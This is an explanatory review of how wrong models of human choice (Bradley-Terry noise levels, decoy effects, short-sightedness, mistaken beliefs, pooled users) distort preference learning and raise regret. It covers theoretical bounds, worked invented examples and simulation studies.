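# Utility Loss from Wrong Models of Human Choice: Theory, Simulation and Human Experiments

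## How a wrong model of someone's choices becomes a worse decision for them

Preference learning means inferring what a person values from their choices. Recommender systems and companies that train chatbots rely on it because people find it easier to choose between two options than to describe exactly what they want. Researchers call the value a person places on each option their latent utility, because it can't be observed directly. To infer utility from choices, a system needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule that gives the probability that a person with a given utility picks each option. If the rule differs from how the person actually chooses, the model is misspecified. The system may then infer the wrong utility, and decisions based on it can leave the person worse off.

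Some misspecification is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relationship between human preferences and human behaviour is much more complex than any model in current use. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that recovers goals from observed behaviour.) The practical question is therefore how much a given error harms the person for whom the system decides.

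### From choices to a decision

Four steps lead from a person's choices to what the person ends up with.

1. The person chooses among some options. Latent utility u guides the choice, and so do haste, habit and whatever else was on the shelf.
2. The system infers a utility. It assumes a choice model and searches for the utility û under which the recorded choices would have been most probable.
3. The system decides. From the options now available it takes the one with the highest û.
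4. The person receives the true utility u of that option.

The options at the decision step usually differ from the ones the person chose among earlier. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give this as the reason for inferring a utility at all, because a system that only had to repeat a person's behaviour in familiar situations could copy it. Small errors can also grow in new situations. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify slight differences between the inferred utility and the true one, which is why they bound the error in the inferred utility and not the quality of the final decision.

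A person's choices alone are not enough to determine which choice model is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues their preferences and one who acts to frustrate them, and that favouring the simpler explanation does not distinguish the two. Researchers therefore have to base part of the choice model on something else, such as psychology or a calibration task in which they already know the person's goal. Often they choose that part for mathematical convenience.

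### The Bradley-Terry model

The convenient choice is the Bradley-Terry model, also known as the logit model. For n options it sets

P(person picks i) = exp(β·u(i)) / [exp(β·u(1)) + … + exp(β·u(n))]

The scale β describes how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes ever closer to always picking the best. For any two options A and B the formula implies

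odds of A to B = exp(β·(u(A) − u(B)))

so only the difference in utility matters. Adding a third option to the menu leaves the odds between A and B where they were, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. When researchers apply the same formula to actions or whole plans, they describe the person as Boltzmann-rational: better plans are exponentially more likely.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe Bradley-Terry as the foundational preference model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which developers train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. The model is practical because fitting it amounts to logistic regression on differences in utility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives training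 a simple quantity to minimise. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that only differences in that number affect the choice. It also assumes that comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who made them. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

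### Measuring the loss

The measure of loss that matches the last of the four steps is regret:

regret = u(best available option) − u(option the system picked)

Regret is zero when the system picks the best option and positive otherwise. It doesn't depend directly on the inferred utility û, so the person loses nothing if û is badly wrong but still ranks the best option first.

Inference error, the distance between û and u, is separate from regret. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) reports the two separately in simulations that test a neural approximation of a cognitive model of choice (CRCS). Papers define regret differently. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) compares the system's decision with the one it would have made under the correct choice model, which may not be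 the best decision. Regret in this sense can be negative when a wrong assumption happens to push the system towards the truth.

A third quantity, accuracy in predicting choices, is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified models, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but minor errors in how it represents the plan might pull its accuracy below 99%. Comparing the two models on prediction would then favour the one that is wrong about what the person wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.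 It is easy to predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, but a correct prediction is little evidence of what they value.

Regret is harder to measure because it requires the true utility. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses simulated people because inferring real people's utilities from their behaviour or self-reports would itself require a choice model. In a simulation, the researcher specifies the utility. But to measure the loss from misspecification, the simulation must be mismatched, meaning that the simulated person follows a different choice model from the one the system assumes. In a matched simulation, where the two models are the same, there is no such loss.

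Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which they may be unable to weigh on one scale. In that case, the true utility of the best option, and therefore regret, may have no definite value. They consider this kind of inference unsuitable outside narrow tasks and settings where people are willing to trade off their values against each other. The case for using regret is strongest in those settings, such as choosing a hotel by price and rating.

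### Ways a choice model can be wrong

The simplest error is in the assumed noise level. Someone ordering lunch in a hurry taps the wrong dish, and a system that assumes careful choice treats the slip as a preference. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show why setting the rationality parameter β too high is dangerous. If the chosen dish has utility g below the best one, the model under the true utility gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β·g). With g = 1, this ceiling is 0.37 at β = 1 but below 0.00005 at β = 10, so a single slip nearly rules out the true utility. If the person never slips, the true utility stays among the best-fitting ones at any β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when there is no good estimate.

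Context effects are changes in preference between two options caused by the other options available. De Peuter and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which people choose between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, and 70% choose Paris and 30% London. A third option is then added, a London trip without coffee, which nobody has reason to prefer to London with coffee. If 40% now choose London with coffee, the inferior trip has acted as a decoy. A logit model with fixed utilities cannot produce this increase, because a new option can only take share from the existing ones. A system that uses such a model has to account for the extra choices by raising its estimate of how much people like London.

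Researchers disagree about how often real choices look like this. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys and two related context effects robustly shift the share of one existing option relative to another. *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, also a meta-analysis, found violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives throughout. It found violations of regularity, the principle that a new option never raises the share of an old one, only where the decoy favoured a higher-quality brand. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2022) describes the decoy effect as robust when people see the options as numbers. According to Rath et al., Trendl and colleagues found an effect of precisely zero in 2021 when the options were films. Rath et al. suspect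 that some recent failures to find the effect arose because the decoy was not truly inferior to its target. A logit model is probably a worse description of someone comparing prices and ratings in a table than of someone choosing a film.

A system can also be wrong about which options the person noticed. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap pack in dull packaging that contains more peanuts. The shopper sees only the flashy pack and buys it. A system that assumes the shopper compared both infers a preference for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the extreme case, the person chooses the worst of the options the system wrongly assumes they considered, and the system infers the opposite of their true preferences.

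People with a short planning horizon give too little weight to what comes later. Chan and colleagues model this in several ways, such as counting only the rewards of the next few steps, or hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. A hyperbolic discounter may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such discounting also leads people to procrastinate. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman with nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, who leaves it to the last possible day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days of delay, a system that assumes her choices are rational apart from random noise infers with high confidence that she does not care about the task, whereas a system that allows for hyperbolic discounting never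 reaches that conclusion. An assistant acting on the mistaken inference might well stop reminding her.

A person's mistaken beliefs lead to similar errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk and miss that they wanted a drink. Evans and colleagues work through a case with a closed noodle shop, where the walker's route suggests a liking for noodles if the walker thought the shop was open, but gives no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

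The last error is to treat many people as one. Suppose two people share a streaming account, and one watches only documentaries while the other watches only cartoons. Fitting a model of a single viewer to their choices gives a mild preference for both, which describes neither person. More data of the same kind may not help. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons between two options cannot identify the different types of people who made them, and that rankings of at least three options are necessary.

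### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. A person chooses holiday flats by location (attribute 1) and comfort (attribute 2), and the utility of a flat is

u = w × location + (1 − w) × comfort

with a true weight w of 0.5. Flat A scores (8, 4) and flat B scores (4, 8), so both have a utility of 6 and the person is indifferent between them. Asked to choose between those two many times, the person would pick each about half the time.

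The booking site also lists flat D, at (3, 7), a decoy that is worse than B on both attributes. With all three on the page, the person picks A 38% of the time, B 60% and D 2%. Adding D raises B's share by ten percentage points, which is the strong form of the decoy effect.

The system assumes a logit model with a scale of 0.5 and fits it to the odds between A and B. The utility difference u(A) − u(B) equals 8w − 4, so the model requires

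0.5 × (8w − 4) = ln(38/60) = −0.457

which gives w ≈ 0.386. The true weight is 0.5, so the inference error is about 0.114. The person now appears to care more about comfort than about location.

Next the system books a flat on the person's behalf. What the error costs depends on which flats are free.

| Flats available | Inferred utilities | System books | True utilities | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
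| E (9, 3) or F (5, 6) | 5.31 and 5.61 | F | 6.0 and 5.5 | 0.5 |
| G (9, 5) or F (5, 6) | 6.54 and 5.61 | G | 7.0 and 5.5 | 0 |
| E (9, 3) or H (5, 6.9) | 5.31 and 6.17 | H | 6.0 and 5.95 | 0.05 |
| J (90, 30) or K (50, 60) | 53.1 and 56.1 | K | 60 and 55 | 5 |

The inferred weight is the same in every row. The difference u(E) − u(F) equals 7w − 3, which changes sign at w = 3/7, or about 0.429. The inferred weight is below that point and the true weight is above it, so the system books the wrong flat. G overtakes F at w = 0.2, and both weights are higher than that, so the error does no harm. With H in place of F, the system again books the wrong flat, but the two flats are so nearly equal that the person would barely notice. J and K are E and F with every score multiplied by ten, as if much more were at stake, so the regret is ten times as large.

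So an inference error causes a loss only if the weight at which the decision flips lies between the inferred weight and the true one. The loss is then the true difference in utility between the two options. A person who knew only that a system had recovered w to within 0.114 could not tell whether to expect a loss of 5 or no loss.

The error also depends on the assumed scale, β. Fitting the model to the odds between A and B gives w = 0.5 + ln(38/60)/(8β), so a lower β produces a larger error. Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when choices are noisy, but that would make the error worse here, because a decoy shifted the odds, not random slips. An engineer could detect the problem from flat D's share of choices. With a scale of 0.5 and a weight of 0.386, the logit model predicts a share of 27%, but the actual share was 2%. Fitting the scale along with the weight gives β ≈ 3.4 and w ≈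 0.483, which reproduces all three shares exactly and leads the system to correctly book E over F. The perfect fit doesn't prove that the model is right, because two free parameters can match almost any three shares in which B beats D. The weight is still slightly off, and the system still books H over E.

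## What theory says about the size of the loss

Once a system has inferred a utility, a short argument limits how much its errors can cost. Suppose the inferred utility û is within e of the true utility u on every available option. Call the truly best option a, and the option the system picks b. Then:

1. u(a) ≤ û(a) + e, because û is within e of u on option a.
2. û(a) ≤ û(b), because the system picked b.
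3. û(b) ≤ u(b) + e, because û is within e of u on option b.

Together these give u(a) ≤ u(b) + 2e, so regret is at most 2e.

Regret can be as large as the bound, though it is usually smaller. If u(a) = 1 and u(b) = 0, a system that infers 0.5 for both has an error of e = 0.5 and may pick b, for a regret of 1. An error that is the same for every option doesn't change which one the system picks, so it makes sense to subtract it before measuring e. In the holiday example, the system's estimate was 0.69 too low for flat E and 0.11 too high for flat F. Subtracting the common part leaves an error of 0.40 on each flat and a bound of 0.80. The regret was 0.5, which is the bound minus the 0.30 by which the system's estimate for F exceeded its estimate for E.

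The bound also requires û and u to be on the same scale. Multiplying û by a hundred would not change any decision, but it would make e much larger.

### Decisions on a sliding scale

A system that books a flat picks either the right one or the wrong one. Many other decisions are a matter of degree, and in those a small error usually reduces utility by far less than 2e.

Suppose an adviser decides what share s of a client's savings to put into stocks, with the rest in a safe account. Stocks return m more than the account on average, the variance of their return is v, and the client's aversion to risk is g. A standard formula for the client's gain from investing is

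gain(s) = m·s − ½·g·v·s²

which is highest at s = m/(g·v). With m = 5%, v = 0.04 and g = 4, the best share is 31.25%. The gain is then worth 0.78% of the savings a year, or about $780 on $100,000.

Suppose the adviser infers the wrong g. Perhaps the client once picked some risky funds because they were at the top of a list, and the adviser mistook this for a deliberate choice. If the adviser assumes g′ instead of g, the client loses a fraction (g/g′ − 1)² of the gain.

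| Assumed risk aversion (true value 4) | Share in stocks | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.6% | 25% |
| 4.4 | 28.4% | 0.8% |
| 3.6 | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 78.1% | 225% |

An error of 10% in risk aversion loses only about 1% of the gain, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the right share in stocks. At g′ = 1.6, the client would be better off without the adviser. At g′ = 2, the client holds twice the right share and would be no worse off with no stocks. An adviser who is too cautious can lose at most the whole gain, but there is no limit to the loss from being too bold.

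The 2e bound is much larger than the actual loss here. With g′ = 3.6 and shares between 0 and 100%, the bound is 0.8% of the savings a year, slightly more than the whole gain from investing, while the actual loss is about 0.01%.

### From a wrong choice model to a wrong utility

Both calculations start from an error in utility, but it is harder to determine how large that error becomes when the choice model is slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues give one discouraging answer and one encouraging one.

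They describe the person's utility by a parameter θ, such as the weight on price, and measure inference error as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They measure the error in the choice model by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's actual behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's true probability to the probability the model gave it, averaged over the person's actual choices. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

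The discouraging result applies when the person chooses from a continuous range, as with a slider. For any assumed model, any record of choices and any divergence above zero, Hong and colleagues construct a person who stays within that divergence of the model in every situation, and for whom each recorded choice was the single most likely one, but whose θ the system gets badly wrong. They state that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible values of θ. One half looks too high, because a value inferred in the middle of a range is only half the range from either end, which makes the squared error a quarter of the range squared. An error of half the range would still make the inference useless.

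Their illustration uses a slider from 0 to 1. People with θ near 1 like high settings, and people with θ near 0 like low ones. The system observes one choice, close to 1, and infers a θ close to 1. But the person's θ is near 0, and the choice came from a quirk that makes settings in a tiny band around it a billion times more likely than they would otherwise be. If the band is a trillionth of the slider wide, the quirk accounts for fewer than one in a thousand of the person's choices, so the assumed model is almost exactly right about this person.

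Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data are. The record is also unrepresentative. Each recorded setting is the most likely one, but the settings right next to it are very unlikely. Ten choices in a row from a band that attracts fewer than one choice in a thousand would have a probability below 10⁻³⁰.

The encouraging result needs two assumptions. One is that a single value of θ fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each choice's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Each choice then points to one region of θ, and the fit gets steadily worse outside it. Under these assumptions,

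average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence

With unlimited data the proof is short. Write K(θ) for the divergence between the person's actual choices and the assumed model's predictions at θ.

1. Fitting the model picks the value θ̃ at which K is lowest.
2. Because of the curvature, K at the true value θ* is at least K(θ̃) + (c/2)(θ̃ − θ*)².
3. K(θ̃) cannot be negative, so (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c)·K(θ*).

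This version uses only the curvature of the assumed model, which an engineer can check. Hong and colleagues also assume this curvature for the person's real behaviour, which nobody can check directly.

The strength of the bound depends on the curvature c. Suppose two options differ by x units on one attribute and the system wants to learn the weight θ on that attribute. In a logit model the curvature is β²x²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. With βx = 1, it is 0.25 when the choice is a toss-up and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error in θ of up to 0.28 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. If the weight must lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 1.4 rules nothing out. So a slightly wrong choice model can do the most damage when the system learns from questions whose answers were nearly certain in advance. The bound limits the squared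 error in proportion to the divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

Log-concavity can fail even without quirks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up may have a low or high θ, so the fit has two peaks.

They also work out the divergence for two familiar biases: a wrong belief about what actions lead to, and too little weight on the future. For the second, let γ be the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If the system assumes γ̃ and the person uses γ*, the divergence is at most

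2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

This shrinks to zero as the two factors approach each other, but it can be very large even when they are close. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 167. For comparison, the divergence is 1.6 when someone always takes the same action and the model predicts a random pick among five. The formula proves that a small enough error in the discount factor is safe, but not that an error of 0.01 is small enough.

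### When almost any goal is possible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They study tasks with several steps, where a reward function gives the utility of each step, and they object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but doesn't change any decision. A very weak preference for tea over coffee is numerically close to a very weak preference for coffee over tea, yet the two lead to opposite decisions.

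Their own measure, a STARC metric, compares how two reward functions rank all possible plans. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the person's best and worst plans.

Skalse and Abate call a choice model robust to a certain kind of person if, whatever that person's reward function, a system using the model infers one within a distance ε of it. They assume that the system has complete information about the person's behaviour, so none of the error comes from a shortage of data. They show that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust if and only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within ε of the real one. A model in which people always choose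 the best plan cannot guarantee a small error for anyone, because people who share the same best plan may rank the other plans differently.

Assuming the wrong β is a common mistake that easily passes this test. The system infers rewards that are all too large or too small by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking of plans. A wrong β did matter in the holiday example, because the two weights had to add up to 1 and the system could not rescale the utility to compensate. An earlier theorem covers more errors than a wrong β. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann-rational model finds the right best plans for anyone who has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities.

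That theorem assumes the system has the right discount factor and knows where each action leads. The same paper conjectures that a discount factor close to the right one would give similar rankings of plans, but the 2024 paper proves that this fails in the worst case. However small the error in the discount factor, there are people for whom the inferred reward function is at a distance of 0.5 or more, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next.

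An invented example shows how this happens. Someone can stop at a bar on the way home, for pleasure tonight and a hangover tomorrow. They give tomorrow 90% of the weight of tonight, and they choose to stop at the bar. Perhaps the pleasure is worth 1 and there is no hangover. Or perhaps the pleasure is worth 37 and the hangover costs 40, since 37 − 0.9 × 40 is also 1. Both explanations fit the same choice. Suppose the second is true, but the system assumes that the person gives tomorrow 95% of the weight. It then infers a combination of pleasure and hangover that is worth 1 at that weight, while the real combination is worth 37 − 0.95 × 40 = −1. The system therefore recommends the bar, although the real values would lead it to advise against going, even at the weight it assumes.

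The example depends on large rewards that almost cancel out. To reverse a preference of 1, the hangover must be worse than 20 when the discount factors differ by 0.05, and worse than 1,000 when they differ by 0.001. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, so a bad enough hangover always exists. Hong and colleagues cap the size of rewards, so the damage shrinks as the discount factors converge.

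The errors in the discount factor and the inferred rewards can also cancel. If the system plans with the same wrong discount factor in the same environment, it will recommend what the person already does. The errors stop cancelling when someone corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred rewards, or when the system moves to a new environment.

A wrong transition model, or model of where each action leads, has the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an attempt to move right leads right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Someone who keeps trying to move right may value all three moves at 1, or may value the diagonal moves at 2 and the straight one at −1, which also averages to 1. If the system models the ground as dry, so that every attempt to move right goes straight right, it infers that the person likes going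 straight right, even though in the second case they dislike it.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to the opposite ranking. Someone who values tea 0.001 above coffee behaves almost exactly like someone with the reverse preference, so a slight error in the data can make one look like the other. The resulting loss can still be small, since serving the wrong drink lowers that person's reward by only 0.001. The STARC distance between the two people is nevertheless 1, the maximum, because STARC measures regret relative to the gap between a person's own best and worst plans.

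### Why the two analyses disagree

Both groups prove their results for slightly wrong models of nearly rational people, but they let the system infer different things and measure its mistakes differently.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| What the system infers | A parameter θ that the data pin down | A reward for every possible step, with no limit on size |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how plans rank |
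| Which people count | One person with a given θ, averaged over possible records of choices | Everyone, so one bad case is enough |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Small error, if log-concavity holds | Error can be as large as for an unrelated reward function |

The first row explains most of the disagreement. In a task with ten situations and four actions, a reward for every combination of situation, action and next situation takes 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Behaviour supplies only 30, three per situation, because the probabilities of the four actions must add up to 1. If the choice model is right, the missing information is harmless, because reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well rank all plans the same way. This is no longer true if the discount factor or the transition model is wrong. Hong and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that a single θ fits best.

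Skalse and Abate criticise that assumption as false in most real cases, and they call log-concavity opaque. Both criticisms are fair for a system that tries to infer someone's goals from long stretches of behaviour, but they are weaker for one that learns two or three weights from choices between hotels. Such a system needs no discount factor, and well-chosen questions can identify the weights. The bound from Hong and colleagues is more relevant to this kind of system, and combined with the 2e argument it also limits regret. If a change of 0.1 in θ shifts no option's utility by more than 0.5, an error of 0.1 in θ causes regret of at most 1.

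Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that restricting the possible reward functions might remove the bad cases. In the bar example, capping the value of an evening out at 10 would be enough. But the person's real reward function must also satisfy the restriction. They leave open whether similar results hold for people who discount hyperbolically.

### Preferences and biases from behaviour alone

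Every assumed choice model is wrong to some degree, but a system can't learn the model and the preferences together from behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce the observed behaviour.

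More data would not help, because the argument already assumes the system can predict everything the person will do. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

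- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

Any explanation of the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, and a few more lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of these three explanations. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest possible explanation. Negating both the planner and the reward function adds just as little code, so simplicity doesn't rule out a person who acts to frustrate their own preferences.

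Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. One could reply that the shortest description of what people do may have to include their goals and biases, in which case the sensible explanation would be about as short as the others. Even then, simplicity would not distinguish it from its negative.

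Another reply is that people choose as well as their limited computing capacity allows, so that many apparent biases are efficient shortcuts. This assumption would give the system a good deal of information about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that it is extremely difficult to apply and wrongly treats human goals as roughly those of evolution.

A more practical response is to learn biases from data while giving the system some help. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the choice model and the reward function in separate steps. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is hard.

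Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for the smallest sufficient set. Quite weak assumptions might help a lot. If someone is told to reach a flag and usually reaches it, a planner that always fails cannot be the right model of that person for that task. To rule it out for other tasks, the system needs only the further assumption that people don't plan in reverse when they switch tasks. Learning how strong a particular bias is would take much more.

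### One model fitted to many people

A choice model can be right about every individual and still fail when a developer fits it to everyone at once. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this case for chatbots. Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities and the same β, but the training method looks for a single model that suits them all. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case value of

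(highest average utility achievable) / (average utility under the trained model)

A distortion of 1 would mean the method always does as well as possible. A distortion of 5 means that in the worst case users get a fifth of the utility they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues compare three methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one utility to all the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate utility. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a chatbot whose answers win at least half of the comparisons against any rival. Developers usually limit how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point, which affects the results.

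| Method | Worst-case distortion when β is large |
|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2, with or without the limit; no method can guarantee less |
| RLHF and DPO, without the limit | At least about β |
| RLHF and DPO, with the limit | Exponential in β or unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare |

An invented case shows where β/2 comes from. A chatbot can present an answer as a table or as prose, and β is 10. Of 100 users, 90 get a utility of 0.023 from the table and 0 from the prose. The other 10 use screen readers that cannot handle the table, so they get 0 from the table and 1 from the prose. When asked to compare the two, the larger group picks the table 55.7% of the time and the smaller group almost never does. Overall, the table wins 50.15% of comparisons.

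Without other constraints, all three methods would therefore choose the table. Its average utility is 0.9 × 0.023 = 0.021, compared with 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the prose. The ratio is 4.8, just below β/2 = 5. A cleverer method could not do better with the same data, because 100 identical users who preferred the table by 0.0006 would also produce 50.15%. This example has only two options, so it does not explain why RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees than Nash learning. With more options, the pooled choices may not fit any single utility function, and RLHF's compromise then depends on which pairs people compared most often.

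Distortion increases with β because people make fewer mistakes, and the frequency of mistakes shows how strong their preferences are. At β = 1, the 90 users who barely distinguish the two answers choose almost at random, while the other 10 still pick the prose 73% of the time. The table's share of the votes falls to 48.2%, so the prose wins. At β = 10, the smaller group already votes almost unanimously for the prose, so the result would hardly change if they preferred it even more strongly.

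Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set. If the 90 users each got an extra 0.5 from either version of the answer, average utility would be 0.471 for the table and 0.55 for the prose, and the ratio would drop from 4.8 to 1.17. The regret from choosing the table would still be 0.079 per user.

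## Simulated people in small planning problems

The theorems give the best and worst cases but not the loss in an ordinary case. To estimate that loss, researchers simulate a person whose true utility they choose, have the system infer the person's goals, and use the true utility to compute the loss. Simulation also lets them choose the person's bias, which, as Chan and colleagues point out, they can't do with a volunteer. Real people have a mixture of biases, some of them not yet described.

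Four studies from 2020 to 2022 took this approach with small planning problems, in which a person moves through a series of situations and collects rewards.

| Study | Planning problems | What the system gets wrong | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Random problems, a 5×5 grid, merging in traffic | The kind of bias | Inference error |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 10×10 grids, a driving simulator | The level of rationality, β | Regret |
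| Hong and colleagues | 8×4 grids, the game Lunar Lander | The person's foresight, skill and beliefs about what actions do | Inference error |
| Freedman and colleagues | 20×20 grids | Which options the person had | Regret relative to the correct model |

### Biased people and the Boltzmann model

A perfect planner values each situation s by the formula

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

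where P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. Chan and colleagues simulate eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part of this formula at a time.

| Part changed | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| max | Boltzmann noise: better actions are only more likely |
| P | Illusion of control: the person misjudges how random the outcomes are |
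| P | Optimism or pessimism: good outcomes look more or less likely than they are |
| r | Prospect bias: large rewards count for less than their size, and losses may loom larger than gains |
| + | Extremal bias: the most intense moment counts, not the total |
| γ | Short-sightedness, in three versions: a low discount factor, a fixed number of steps, or hyperbolic discounting |

The random problems have ten situations and two actions. The system has to infer three rewards with four possible values each, so there are 64 candidate reward functions. It uses up to 30 steps of behaviour to calculate the exact probability of each candidate, so a flaw in the search can't distort the result.

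The measure of inference error is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system ends up giving to the true reward function. If the 64 candidates start out equally likely, a system that learns nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16. A system that gives the true function a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, which is worse than learning nothing.

When the system knew the person's bias, the bias often did little harm and sometimes helped. For every bias except prospect bias, Chan and colleagues found at least one strength at which the system learned more from 30 steps of the biased person's behaviour than from 30 steps of a perfectly rational person's. They picked the most favourable strength of each bias for their statistical test, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help. Extreme strengths often made inference worse.

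Biases can help with inferring rewards because a rational person may do the same thing under many different reward functions. In one grid, a reward of 4 lies beyond a detour around a hole, and a second, nearer reward is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person always makes the detour, so their path provides no evidence about the nearer reward. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and otherwise makes the detour, so their path reveals its value. Random mistakes can also be informative, because their frequency shows how strong the person's preferences are.

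Chan and colleagues then had the system treat every person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The harm from this mistake was far larger than any difference between biases, and in some cases the system would have done better to skip inference. They show the comparison in a chart without printed values.

A correct model of human choice limits the damage a bias can do. At worst, the bias makes behaviour uninformative, so the average log loss can't exceed that of a system that learns nothing. With a wrong model, the loss has no such limit, because the system can become confident of something false.

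In the example, a short-sighted person moves across a 5×5 grid of ice. Two cells hold rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and falling into a hole subtracts 10. One move in five slips sideways. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so their plan can include the reward at the bottom of the grid but not the one at the top.

1. The person heads for the bottom reward, whatever the top one is worth.
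2. The system assumes that the person took both rewards into account. On that assumption, the path makes sense only if the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one.
3. The system therefore all but rules out the possibility that the top reward is much larger, even if the true values are 4 at the top and 1 at the bottom.

With the correct model, the system would have learned something about the bottom reward and remained uncertain about the top one. The wrong model produces a very confident estimate because β is so high. The person takes several wrong steps and, as with the mistaken lunch order, even one can nearly rule out the true rewards.

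However, the finding that skipping inference can be better is based on log loss, which measures the accuracy of beliefs about rewards. The study did not test whether skipping inference can also lead to better decisions, as measured by regret.

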